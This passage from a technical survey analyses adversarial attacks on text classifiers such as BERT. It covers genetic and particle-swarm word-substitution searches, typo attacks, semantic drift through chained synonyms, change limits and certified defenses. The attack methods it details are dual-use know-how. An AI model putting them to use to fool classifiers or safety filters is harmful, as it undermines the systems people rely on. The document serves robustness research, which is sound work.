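| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that all 21 fail | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 1 in 2 million | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 11% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 34% | 13.2 |
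| 1% | 81% | 19.0 |

For the two film sentences under a grammar rule, q is 1/2 and the fallback almost never happens. If q were 10%, the fallback would happen about 11% of the time. In a population of 60, each generation has 59 children, so about six or seven of them would be parents carried over without mixing.

These figures understate the loss of variety, because a child that passes may be a copy of one parent. If the parents differ at k positions, word-by-word crossover takes all k words from the same parent with probability 2/2ᵏ. The child is then identical to that parent and is sure to pass any rule that compares texts with the original. With four differences, copies alone give a pass rate of 12.5%, so a pass rate of 10% is possible only if the parents differ at five or more positions.

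At exactly five, copies account for 6.25 of the 10 percentage points. About 89% of crossovers end with a child that passes, and 62.5% of those children are copies, so about 56% of all crossovers produce a passing copy. Adding the 11% that fall back on a parent, about 67% of children would start out identical to a parent, and only a third would mix the two. Retrying keeps the texts valid but favors copies, which contribute nothing new.

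Mutation restores some of the variety by giving most of these copies a new word. But TextAttack's mutation step keeps a replacement only if it raises the score, and if it finds none, the text enters the next generation unchanged. Selection makes the repetition worse because the fittest candidates are the most likely to become parents. The attack may therefore copy the same few texts many times and fill the population with similar candidates. Crossing two similar candidates is more likely to produce a valid child, but they share most of their edits, so they have little to exchange.

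Under a very strict rule, the genetic attack becomes something close to several mutation-only searches running side by side. It still has to evaluate a large population, but crossover seldom combines useful edits from different candidates. Yoo's team does not report how often children failed the test, so it is unclear how close their runs came to behaving this way.

Burger and Walter use a similar fallback with single-cut crossover, taking an arbitrary parent if it produces no valid child. They limited the population to 10 and the search to at most 10 generations because each explanation takes a lot of computation. One copied parent therefore fills a tenth of the population. TextAttack's users can make the fallback more frequent by setting the number of retries to zero, which saves time but reduces variety.

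### Crossover in a particle swarm

Particle swarm optimization is a search method that keeps a population of candidates, called particles, and moves each one toward good solutions already found. In the attack by Zang and colleagues, a particle is an altered text. Moving toward another text means copying some of its words, which is a form of crossover. Genetic search draws two parents from the current population, whereas a particle mixes with the best text in its own history and the best text that any particle has found.

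The attack uses 60 particles and runs for up to 20 rounds. It creates each particle by changing one random word of the original. In every round, a particle may move toward its own best text and then toward the swarm's best text. Over the search, the chance of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the chance of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so particles explore separately at first and later gather around the swarm's best text. A particle may then mutate, which is less likely the more of its words already differ from the original.

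During a move, each word has its own probability of being replaced by the word in the better text. This probability depends on a number v, the particle's velocity at that position, through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A velocity of 0 gives 50%, and higher values give more. After each round, the attack updates the velocity:

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

Here x is the particle's current word at that position, p is the word in its own best text, and g is the word in the swarm's best text. I equals 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 toward 0.2, so old velocities count for less as the search goes on.

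As printed, the formula lowers the velocity where the particle's word differs from the best texts, which makes copying less likely where it would change the text. TextAttack reverses the signs, giving a higher value to words that differ. Its documentation puts the probability that a word changes between 4.7% and 95.3%.

These probabilities determine how often a move splits a linked pair. If a move copies each word with probability s, it copies exactly one of them with probability 2s(1 − s). At s = 1/2 this is 50%, the same as in word-by-word crossover. At either end of TextAttack's range it is about 9%, because the move nearly always copies both words or neither. A swarm therefore splits the pair less often than a genetic search does when both words' velocities are near the same end of the range. If the velocities are very different, though, the risk can exceed 50%.

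A particle's move can produce the same combinations as genetic crossover, so it is safe under the same rules. For other rules, TextAttack tests the result, makes up to 21 attempts, and is meant to leave the particle in place if they all fail. It also requires both texts to have the same number of words, which rules out the misalignment that deletions cause.

Code quoted in a user's GitHub report suggests that this fallback may be faulty. The code passes the best text to the moving routine as the starting point and the particle as the destination. If every attempt failed, the routine would return its starting point, so the particle would become a copy of the best text. Several particles that failed in the same round while moving toward the swarm's best text would all become identical, which would reduce variety more than if they had stayed put.

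TextAttack also includes LEAP, a variant in which the copying probabilities of all the words in a text add up to 1, so a move copies about one word on average. Such small moves rarely touch a given linked pair, but when they do, they usually copy only one of its words. In a 15-word text with equal probabilities, a move copies exactly one word of the pair with probability 2 × (1/15) × (14/15) = 28/225 and both words with probability 1/225, so on average 28 of every 29 moves that affect the pair split it. A grammar check would reject those 28, so "films are" could hardly ever spread to a particle that contains "film is".

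## How repeated edits carry a text away from its meaning

Mutation can change a text's meaning even without crossover. Suppose an attack replaces words with near-synonyms and edits the last word of "The acting is terrible" three times. "Terrible" becomes "formidable", since both words can describe something that inspires dread. "Formidable" becomes "impressive", and "impressive" becomes "excellent". A thesaurus could list each replacement as a synonym of the word before it, but the sentence now praises the acting.

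This is an example of semantic drift, which can happen whenever an attack compares a new word with the word it replaces instead of with the original word.

### How far and how often words drift

Let w₀ be the vector of the original word, and let w₁, …, wₖ be the vectors of the words that replace it in turn. If each edit can cover a distance of at most d, the triangle inequality gives

‖wₖ − w₀‖ ≤ ‖w₁ − w₀‖ + ‖w₂ − w₁‖ + … + ‖wₖ − wₖ₋₁‖ ≤ kd.

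The 2018 genetic attack limits each edit to a distance of 0.5, so three edits can move a word up to 1.5 from where it started, but only if all three steps point the same way. If the steps are at right angles to each other, k steps of length d move the word √k · d, which is about 0.87 for three steps of 0.5. Random steps in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles, so √k · d is a fair estimate of how far they move a word.

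An attack keeps the replacement that most raises the score for the wrong label. One way to make a complaint score as positive is to make it less of a complaint, so successive edits to a sentiment word will tend to move it toward the opposite opinion.

Repeated edits are common if nothing prevents them. Suppose each of m edits picks one of n words at random. The chance that a given word receives at least two edits is

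1 − (1 − 1/n)^m − (m/n)(1 − 1/n)^(m−1).

An attack that makes 20 edits to a 20-word sentence edits about five of the words (26%) at least twice. This figure is higher if the attack has to leave some words unchanged, and lower in a long review.

| Words the attack can edit | Expected number edited at least twice in 20 edits | Expected number edited at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
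| 20 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

A text accumulates roughly 20 edits over a full run of the genetic attack, which edits every child once per round for up to 20 rounds. Crossover makes little difference to this estimate, because each word in the final text comes from a single line of ancestors, with one edit per round.

A limit on the number of changed words can make repeated edits to the same word more frequent. If the limit is 20% and an attack has already changed four words of a 20-word sentence, changing a fifth would exceed the limit, but changing one of the four again would not.

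### Where chains of synonyms lead

A test by Jia and colleagues shows how far such chains can reach. They wanted a simple defense. If a classifier treated every word and its neighbors as the same word, swapping one for another could not affect it. To be consistent, the classifier would also have to merge the neighbors' neighbors, and so on along every chain.

They computed these groups for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, using the counter-fitted vectors. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbors, so this group held about three-quarters of the words that had any. A classifier that merged the words in it could hardly distinguish praise from complaint, so the researchers dropped the idea.

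Counter-fitting pushes "good" and "bad" apart, but it works on pairs of words. It doesn't stop a chain of substitutions from getting from one to the other in small steps, where each new word is close to the last and only slightly closer to the opposite meaning.

The test shows that the vectors themselves have no gap wide enough to stop drift, but it doesn't show how often an attack would get all the way from "terrible" to "excellent". That chain might need more edits than the attack has rounds. Some substitutions may also work in only one direction, because a word can be among another's eight nearest neighbors without the reverse being true. The language model would remove some steps too.

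### Typos that pile up

Character-level attacks misspell words instead of replacing them, and their edits can drift in the same way. The table shows four successive typos in "miserable". Each changes the previous version only slightly, and none changes the first or last letter.

| Version | Latest edit | Edit distance from "miserable" |
|---|---|---|
| misreable | Swap "e" and "r" | 2 |
| misreble | Drop "a" | 2 |
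| misrevle | Replace "b" with "v", its neighbor on the keyboard | 3 |
| mirsevle | Swap "s" and "r" | 4 |

Most readers would recognize "misreable" as "miserable" at once, but few would recognize "mirsevle" out of context. Edit distance has no swap operation, so the swapped letters in "misreable" count as two edits. Typos can also turn a word into a different one. "Good" becomes "bad" in three steps, through "god" and "gad", and a spell-checker would accept every step.

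Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used rules that prevent both outcomes. They relied on psycholinguistic studies in which people could read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Their attacker can swap, drop or add inner letters, or replace one with a neighbor on the keyboard. It cannot edit stop words or words of fewer than four letters, and it must put a second typo in a different word.

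One typo cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. In a small check with human readers, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. Because the attack needed so few typos, a ban on repeats did not stop it.

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker misspell every word, but each misspelling had to be a single typo away from the original word and keep its first and last letters. "The movie was miserable" could become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable".

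Even with at most one typo per word, an attacker has many options. Inserting a letter into "the" can produce 51 different strings, deleting the "h" produces one, and replacing the "h" produces 25. Including the unchanged word, that makes 78 options. There are 182 options for "movie", 78 for "was" and 390 for "miserable", so "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions.

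Keeping a word's first and last letters in place is not enough to keep it readable without a limit on edits. Jones and colleagues also studied an attacker who can rearrange the inner letters freely. "Perturbation" has 907,200 such arrangements, and repeated swaps of neighboring inner letters can produce all of them, including "ptiarotubren". Context often helps people work out a scrambled word, but a sentence full of them is slow to read at best.

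Shared typos link words into chains, much as shared synonyms do. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". This puts "at" and "about" in the same chain, even though they have no typo in common.

Jones's team gave all the words linked by a chain of typos the same code, a defense that Jia's team had rejected for synonyms. BERT's average accuracy on unaltered text across six tasks fell from 86.2% to 72.7%. Splitting the chains at rare words such as "abet" raised it to 76.1%. Merging typo chains lowers accuracy but is workable, probably because words that look alike seldom all matter for the same task, whereas "good" and "bad" matter for every sentiment classifier.

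In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) dropped one typo rule at a time to measure how much each hindered the attacker. Their attack, Charmer, targeted two BERT-based film-review classifiers. One had a typo corrector in front of it, and the other used the codes from Jones's team.

| Rule dropped | Attack success against the typo corrector | Attack success against the codes |
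|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| No second edit to the same word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No edits to words under four characters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Last character stays fixed | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| First character stays fixed | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |

The ban on second edits weakened the attack by only about four percentage points in each case, far less than the rules about outer letters and permitted characters did. It looks like a way to keep words recognizable without weakening the attack much, though the attack on the typo corrector needed only about two character edits per review on average, so it had few chances to edit a word twice. The ban could weaken the attack more against a model that takes many edits to fool.

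Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that such rules protect each word more than classification requires, since a reader may lose one word and still follow the sentence. Without the five rules, Charmer limits only the edit distance of the whole text, to 10 characters for most datasets. It adds one edit per round and stops after 10 rounds, so the text can't exceed the limit. But all 10 edits could fall in one word, and three are enough to turn "good" into "bad". Against an undefended BERT, Charmer averaged about 1.5 edits per film review, so few typos could accumulate.

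### Keeping a word close to its original

Designers of word-level attacks can limit drift in several ways. In the table, d is the maximum distance that one edit can cover.

| Remedy | Farthest a word can move from the original | What the search gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Measure every edit from the original word | d | Words outside the original's neighborhood |
| Forbid a second edit | d | The same words, and the chance to revise a choice |
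| Reset before re-editing | d | Words outside the original's neighborhood |
| Allow at most λ edits per position | λd | Words more than λ steps away |

Chaining edits greatly increases the number of words that can end up in a given position. A word with eight neighbors has nine options within one step, counting the word itself. If every neighbor also has eight neighbors, five steps allow up to 1 + 8 + 8² + 8³ + 8⁴ + 8⁵ = 37,449 options. The real number is smaller because the neighbor lists overlap. Many of the extra options are words that no reader would accept as synonyms of the original.

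The most direct remedy is to measure each replacement's distance from the original word. The attack can still edit a word repeatedly, but it rejects any replacement more than a distance d from the original. "Terrible" could still become "formidable", but the attack would reject a later change to "impressive" if that word were more than d from "terrible".

The same principle works for whole sentences. *PivotAttack* (2026) describes an attack on models that reveal only a label. For each word it replaces, the attack tries the nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors and keeps the version of the text whose sentence vector is most similar to that of the original input. It loses less by choosing this way than the 2018 genetic attack would, because without confidence scores it couldn't rank the versions by the victim's response anyway. Choosing the most similar version reduces drift but doesn't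 rule it out, since even the best available word may be a poor match.

A comparison with the original can still miss drift if it covers too little text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) explains that TextFooler and BAE compute sentence similarity only for the newly replaced word and the seven words on either side. In a long review, each 15-word window can pass the similarity check while losses of meaning add up across the text.

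**Forbidding a second edit** is simpler, and many attacks do it. Yoo and colleagues imposed the rule on every search method in their comparison. Roth, Gao and colleagues conclude in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), that it "eliminates a likely source of semantic drift". The rule also keeps the search short. For a greedy search over a text of L words with K synonyms each, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) gives a complexity proportional to K × L, because the search replaces each word at most once.

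Banning second edits to a word makes early choices final. Suppose a greedy attack, which follows a single text, changes "silly" to "goofy" because that raises the score most at the time. After it has changed other words, "absurd" might work better, but the attack can no longer try it. The ban restricts a genetic attack with a varied population less, because another candidate may contain "absurd" at the same position, and crossover can copy it into a child.

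**Resetting a word before re-editing it** prevents this drift. The attack restores the original word before choosing a new replacement from that word's neighbors. "Formidable" would go back to "terrible" and might then become "awful", but it could become "impressive" only if "impressive" were a neighbor of "terrible". The attack can therefore revise a word repeatedly without moving more than one substitution away from the original.

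OpenAttack's fallback rule has the same effect because, when a word is replaced again, the rule takes the new word from the original word's list. A reset differs from restoration, which puts original words back after the attack has succeeded. A reset restores only the word that the attack is about to edit, so a language model may still score the new word with altered words around it.

**Capping the edits per position** lets a word drift, but only so far. Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, chose this for their improved genetic algorithm. They objected that earlier attacks either edited each position once or used only the first k synonyms of the original word. Both rules can leave the search stuck at a text that no single permitted edit improves, and no one value of k suits every word because some words have many more synonyms than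 others. (They describe the 2018 attack as choosing only words that it has not yet changed, which is further evidence against Jia's account of it.)

The attack looks up synonyms of the current word, so it can choose words that aren't on the original word's synonym list. It can also restore the original word, which lets it undo a bad substitution. Unlike a reset, this is optional, and the attack may instead move further from the original.

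Wang and colleagues limit each position to λ replacements "to guarantee that the substituted word is still a synonym". The cap limits the distance from the original word to λd, but it cannot guarantee a synonym, since the change from "terrible" to "excellent" at the start of this section took three edits.

TextAttack caps the edits to each word at five by default. It keeps a count of each word's remaining edits, which a child inherits along with the word. The attack also uses this count as a weight when it picks the next word to edit. An unedited word has a weight of five and a word edited three times has a weight of two, so repeated edits become less likely well before a word reaches the cap.

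Wang's team reported a stronger attack than the 2018 one. On film reviews, it reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 0.9% instead of 7.1%, and changed 6.4% of the words instead of 9.3%. On news stories, it reduced accuracy to 21.5% instead of 24.1%, but changed more of the words, 12.1% instead of 10.3%.

These results don't show how much the repeated edits contributed, because the new attack also used single-cut crossover and built its first population differently, by replacing each word of the text in turn. A lower perturbation rate also doesn't mean less drift, since editing the same word again doesn't raise the rate.

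The team also asked 35 volunteers to classify original and altered film reviews. The volunteers classified 93.7% of the originals correctly and were slightly more accurate on texts from the new attack than on those from the old one. The edits therefore rarely reversed the sentiment of a whole review, but the task did not test whether smaller parts of the meaning survived. In one published example, "a warm and enjoyable experience" became "a lukewarm and agreeable experience". The review remained favorable overall, but "lukewarm" is faint praise at best. This error takes only one edit, because "lukewarm" is close in meaning to "warm" when describing water.

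### Sets of allowed words fixed in advance

Jia's team fixed the list of words allowed at each position before the attack started, which combined measuring changes from the original text with a ban on repeated edits.

For a word w, let N(w) be its eight nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted vectors, leaving out any beyond a distance threshold. For a text x of L words, the set S(x, i) contains the original word xᵢ and every word v in N(xᵢ) that satisfies

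log P(xᵢ₋W, …, xᵢ₋₁, v, xᵢ₊₁, …, xᵢ₊W) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋W, …, xᵢ₊W) − δ.

P is the probability that a language model assigns to a stretch of text. The researchers set W = 6 and δ = 5, so each stretch contains the word and six words on either side. If the logarithms are natural, a replacement passes as long as it makes these 13 words at most e⁵ ≈ 148 times less probable. Unlike the 2018 attack's ranking, which always keeps up to four words, this rule can reject every neighbor. It also uses more context than the 2018 attack, which included only one word on either side because its language model was slow.

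The attacker can use any text that takes one word from each set:

B(x) = S(x, 1) × S(x, 2) × … × S(x, L).

Because this rule applies to each word separately, crossover can never produce a forbidden text from two allowed ones. The order of the edits doesn't matter either, although it would if the attack measured each edit from the latest version rather than the original.

Fixed sets of substitutes exclude words that would fit only after another change. To replace "awful" in "an awful film", for example, "terrible" has to pass the language model's test after "an", even if the attacker could also change "an" to "a". Two allowed words can also clash with each other. Fixed sets stop a single word from moving further from its original meaning through successive substitutions, but they don't limit the total loss of meaning when many words are each replaced once.

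### What fixed sets make it possible to prove

An attack may fail to find an adversarial example only because its search was poor. For a fixed set of allowed texts, a defender can sometimes prove that none of them fools the model. Trying them one by one is impossible, since the median film review in Jia's experiments had 10³¹ allowed versions. The team instead used interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition, to bound the model's output for all of them at once.

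The method works as follows:

1. For each position, it finds the lowest and highest value that any allowed word has in each coordinate of its vector. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed words.
2. It computes the range of values that each layer of the network can produce from the ranges in the layer before.
3. If the correct label still wins in the worst case at the output, the model classifies every allowed version correctly, and the text counts as certified.

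The boxes also contain many points that are not words, so the method can fail to certify a text that is in fact safe. To reduce such failures, the researchers trained their models to keep the worst-case error low as well as the ordinary error. They compared this with standard training and with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training texts. These are the results for a convolutional network on film reviews from IMDB:

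| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Robust training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The genetic attack may miss some adversarial examples, so accuracy under the attack is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst allowed text. The certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the robustly trained network, the true value lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better search could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

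Robust training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Attacks on the robustly trained network either succeeded after a couple of word changes or failed, whereas attacks on the normally trained network often succeeded by accumulating many changes.

Chained edits would make such a proof hopeless. If edits could be repeated without limit, the allowed words for "terrible" could include much of the 19,122-word group, and the box around them would have to contain "good", "bad" and "excellent". A model could be certified only if its prediction did not depend on those words, which are the most useful ones for classifying sentiment.

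Fixed sets also help against typos. The codes from Jones's team map so many misspellings to the same code that a computer can usually check every distinct result. For 66% of the film reviews, all the allowed misspellings of the whole text gave a single coded version. Average accuracy against the worst allowed typos was 71.3% across the six tasks, and this figure is exact. With a typo corrector, accuracy was only 35.3%, even against a limited search. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a different fixed set, all texts within k character edits of the original, so it needs no separate rules about repeats or outer letters.

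A proof of robustness covers only the set of edits it was made for. Charmer's success rate against the codes on film reviews rose from 1% to 100% when it no longer had to follow the five typo rules.

Fixed sets also don't ensure that the allowed texts read well. In one review from Jia's experiments, the attack changed "I thought it was incredible" to "I figured it was unthinkable", and the reviewer's mistaken "how the did it" to "how the am it". In another, the "worst" writing of the year became the "toughest". Each replacement was a single permitted step from the original word, so none resulted from a chain of substitutions. But the rules didn't limit how many words the attack could replace, and it replaced 16 of the about 60 words in the first review.

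## Limits on how much of a text may change

A change limit sets the highest number or share of words or characters that may differ from the original text. Keeping each replacement close to the original word doesn't restrict how many words an attack replaces, so this limit is a separate constraint.

### Words, shares and characters

If x is the original text, n its number of words and x′ the altered text, the usual limits are:

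- a fixed count, H(x, x′) ≤ M, where H is the number of positions with different words
- a share, H(x, x′) ≤ pn
- a character limit, d(x, x′) ≤ k, where d is the edit distance

A percentage limit has to be converted to a whole number of words. The 25% limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for entailment allows 2.25 changes in an average nine-word hypothesis, so the attack can change two words. Their 20% limit allows 20 changes in a 100-word review. In a four-word sentence, 20% is less than one word, so the attack can't change anything.

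*Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead used a fixed limit of 20 changed words for texts of very different lengths. The table shows both kinds of limit applied to the average text in the paper's three datasets and to the nine-word hypothesis.

| Text | Words | Changes allowed by a 20% limit | Share allowed by a 20-word limit |
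|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment hypothesis | 9 | 1 | 100% |
| Question from Yahoo! Answers | 32 | 6 | 63% |
| News story | 38 | 7 | 53% |
| Film review | 227 | 45 | 9% |

A fixed limit on the number of changed words hardly restricts attacks on short texts, while a limit on their share allows many changes in long ones. Either limit can also be too loose to have much effect. Yang's team ran PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, with and without the 20-word limit. Against a convolutional network on film reviews, the limit lowered the success rate from 94.6% to 90.6% and the average number of changed words from 8.6 to 5.9. It blocked only the few attacks that rewrote a review heavily. On the Yahoo! questions, it lowered the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

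Rounding can make two different limits allow the same number of changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) put typos in 10% or 25% of the words in search queries. For its eight-word example, "when does the cannes film festival take place", the 10% version misspells "place" as "plac" and the 25% version misspells "take" as "takr", so each has one typo.

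Limits on character edits suit attacks that misspell words. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* lists several well-known attacks that use such a limit to keep their edits hard to notice. Charmer, the typo attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, usually allows up to 10 character edits, but allows 20 for news stories because they are longer. With 26 letters and the space, a 100-character text offers up to 28 × 201 = 5,628 single edits, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the limit.

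The same limit would exclude most synonym attacks. On news stories, Charmer's texts differed from the originals by an average of 3.7 character edits, and TextFooler's by 53. A limit of 20 would reject the average TextFooler text even if it read well.

### A few bad words can be enough

A limit on how many words may change ignores what each change does. In one of Yang's examples, an attack turned "How do I become a baseball player?" into "How do I become a cubicle player?" The new question is meaningless, but a 20% limit would accept it because only one of the seven words (14%) changed. The method from Yang's team replaced "baseball player" with "ballplayer", which reads naturally, but the same limit would reject it because two of the seven words (29%) were replaced.

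Phrases are especially easy to damage by replacing single words with synonyms. "New York" can become "Fresh York" and "high school" can become "tall school", because "fresh" and "tall" are synonyms of "new" and "high" in other contexts. Yang's method avoids this by looking up synonyms for pairs of neighboring words before it looks up each word separately.

Even in a long text, changing one important word can alter the meaning. An attack on a 59-word film review changed only two words, though a 20% limit would have allowed 11. It replaced "rural" with "rustic" and "really good" with "presumably good", which suggests that the reviewer hadn't seen the film.

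A limit still helps on average, because every change is another chance to spoil the text. If each substitution independently has a 10% chance of spoiling it, a text with two substitutions has an 81% chance of remaining unspoiled, and a text with 20 has only a 12% chance. Alzantot and colleagues expected that a higher limit would raise their attack's success rate but lower the average quality of its texts.

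### How crossover meets a limit

Suppose two parents each have k edits, the most that the limit allows, and all the edits are on different words. Word-by-word crossover copies each of the 2k edits into the child with probability one half, so the child has k edits on average. The chance that it has exactly k is C(2k, k)/4ᵏ, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k edits out of 2k. Having more than k is as likely as having fewer, because every child has a counterpart with exactly the edits it lacks. Therefore

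P(more than k edits) = ½ · (1 − C(2k, k)/4ᵏ).

For k = 2, the child can inherit 16 equally likely combinations of edits. Six have exactly two edits, five have fewer and five have more, so the child exceeds the limit with probability 5/16, or 31%. If mutation then edits a word that neither parent had changed, the six combinations with exactly two edits also exceed the limit, which raises the probability to 11/16, or 69%.

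| Limit k | Over the limit after crossover | Over the limit after one more edit on a fresh word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 44% | 56% |

Parents in a late generation usually share some of their edited positions. If they share s of them, the child has a changed word at all s and inherits each of the other 2(k − s) edits at random, so the formula holds with k − s in place of k. If two parents have ten edits each, eight of them at the same positions, their child exceeds the limit 31% of the time, compared with 41% if they share none. A fresh edit after crossover raises these figures to 69% and 59%. As a population becomes more alike, crossover alone is less likely to exceed the limit, but a fresh edit afterward is more likely to. When both parents have changed exactly the same words, the child is exactly at the limit, so any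 fresh edit exceeds it.

A child cannot exceed the limit while its parents have fewer edits between them than the limit allows, because even if it inherits them all, mutation adds only one more. In a 100-word review with a limit of 20, the genetic attack adds about one edit per round, so the average candidate reaches the limit only around the last of 20 rounds. In a nine-word hypothesis with a limit of two, the first children can already exceed it, because two parents with one edit each pass on both edits a quarter of the time, and mutation then adds a third edit. This may partly explain why the 2018 attack succeeded less often on entailment than on reviews.

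Single-cut crossover makes the number of edits in a child less predictable. Suppose two parents have k edits each, with one parent's edits all in the first half of the text and the other's all in the second half. A cut in the middle then gives the child either all 2k edits or none.

### Rejecting, trimming or charging

An attack can discard a candidate that exceeds the limit, undo some of its edits, or penalize every change in the fitness score. Each option affects the search differently.

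| Response | Where in the search | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the final text | After the search ends | Nothing during the search, which runs as if there were no limit |
| Reject each candidate | After crossover or mutation, before scoring | Candidates with few edits |
| Trim to the limit | After crossover or mutation, before scoring | Candidates exactly at the limit |
| Charge for each change | During selection | Few changes, but with no guaranteed maximum |

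**Rejection** is the simplest way to enforce a limit. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if its text exceeded the limit, which can waste a whole run. If the limit is 20 changes, the search may return a text with 21 when a slightly different one with 20 would also have worked. Checking every candidate against the limit avoids this and saves queries to the victim model. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this when it alters the characters of robot instructions such as "put the bowl on the stove". Before it returns a set of candidates, it removes every one that breaks its hard limits on length, permitted characters or tokenization (how the model splits text into units).

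Testing every candidate also changes the population. If two parents have ten edits each, all on different words, and the limit is ten, only 41% of their children pass a single test after crossover and one fresh edit. The children that pass have 8.9 edits on average. Retrying failed children or falling back on a parent keeps the population full but doesn't remove the preference for mixtures with fewer edits. A candidate at the limit can't accept a fresh edit, so only repeated edits are possible, if the attack allows them.

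**Trimming** keeps every child. In the same example, 75% of the trimmed children have exactly ten edits, so the population clusters at the limit even if fewer changes would be enough. The attacker must also decide which edits to undo. Choosing at random may remove the edits that were misleading the victim, but measuring each edit's effect takes one query per edit.

Undoing an edit puts an original word next to altered ones, as crossing the text with the original would. Trimming edits this way is therefore safe under rules that check each word separately, but it can break rules about how words fit together, such as subject-verb agreement. If the original is "the films seemed dull" and the candidate is "the film is dull", undoing the first edit gives "the films is dull".

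**A charge** works through selection. The fitness of a candidate might be

F = s − λ · H(x, x′)/n,

where s is the victim's score for the wrong label and λ is the price of a change. Suppose one version of a 15-word review scores 0.52 with three changes, and another scores 0.45 with one. If λ = 1, their fitness is 0.32 and 0.38, so the search prefers the second, although only the first has fooled the model. If λ = 0.25, the values are 0.47 and 0.43 and the order reverses. No single price suits every text, and a low one lets the number of changes grow.

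Without a penalty for changing words, every edit that raises the attack score also raises fitness. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* by running a greedy attack against BERT on four film reviews. As the attack score rose, the number of replaced words increased quickly and the similarity to the original fell.

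### Several objectives at once

A search can treat attack strength and the amount of editing as separate objectives, which avoids having to set a weight between them during the search. A candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, which gives a range of compromises between a strong attack and a light edit.

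Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, used three objectives:

- the change in the victim's output, as an absolute value
- the overlap with the original, position by position
- the similarity of the two sentence vectors

The overlap is the number of matching words divided by the number of distinct word–position pairs in the two texts. For n words with m changes, it equals (n − m)/(n + m), so it acts as a penalty on the number of changes. Two changes in a four-word sentence give 2/6 = 1/3, and changing 20% of any text gives 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

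The attack keeps 64 candidates and runs for up to 60 rounds. It mixes texts with single-cut crossover, then ranks parents and children together. In its stronger version, half the population contains only word substitutions, and the other half also contains typos. Each time the attack adds typos, it can select fewer than 10% of the words to alter, or at most one word in a 20-word sentence. This hard limit applies to each round of typos separately, so limiting the total is left to the overlap objective.

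The objectives don't guarantee that the search will find a successful attack. The original text doesn't fool the victim model, but no altered text can dominate it because its overlap and similarity are perfect. As printed, the first objective also rewards a candidate that makes the victim more confident in the correct label, because it measures the size of the change but not its direction.

After the search, the attack still has to choose one text. It takes the candidate with the highest value of

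overlap × similarity / L^1.2,

where L is a language model's loss, which is lower for more fluent text. Liu and colleagues object that this last step brings back the weighting that separate objectives were supposed to avoid. Their own attack, HydraText, also treats the number of changed words as an objective but needs no final weighting. They report that it succeeded about as often as five recent attacks with less noticeable edits, in experiments with 44,237 texts.

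Mathai's team compared their attack with DeepWordBug, which misspells important words. The table gives averages over three victim networks, though the number of changed words varied between them.

| | Success, single sentences | Success, film reviews | Words changed per sentence | Words changed per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathai and colleagues | 65.7% | 36.5% | 1.8 to 2.4 | 11 to 15 |
| DeepWordBug | 43.9% | 18.1% | About 5.9 | About 20 |

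The attack changed fewer words and succeeded more often, but Liu and colleagues judge its results much weaker than those of attacks with a single objective. The 2018 genetic attack, for instance, did far better on reviews, although the victim models and test conditions differed.

In a study with 34 students and researchers, 94% gave the altered text the same label as the original, and 85% thought the two had the same meaning. Average ratings for naturalness and grammar were 3.2 out of 5 for altered texts and 3.5 for originals. The 94% figure measures only agreement on the label, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of cases in which people couldn't tell the texts apart. The objectives also allowed some bad substitutions. For example, one review described people struggling to "comprehend" a shooting, and the attack changed the word to "scavenge".

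### Typos at a fixed rate

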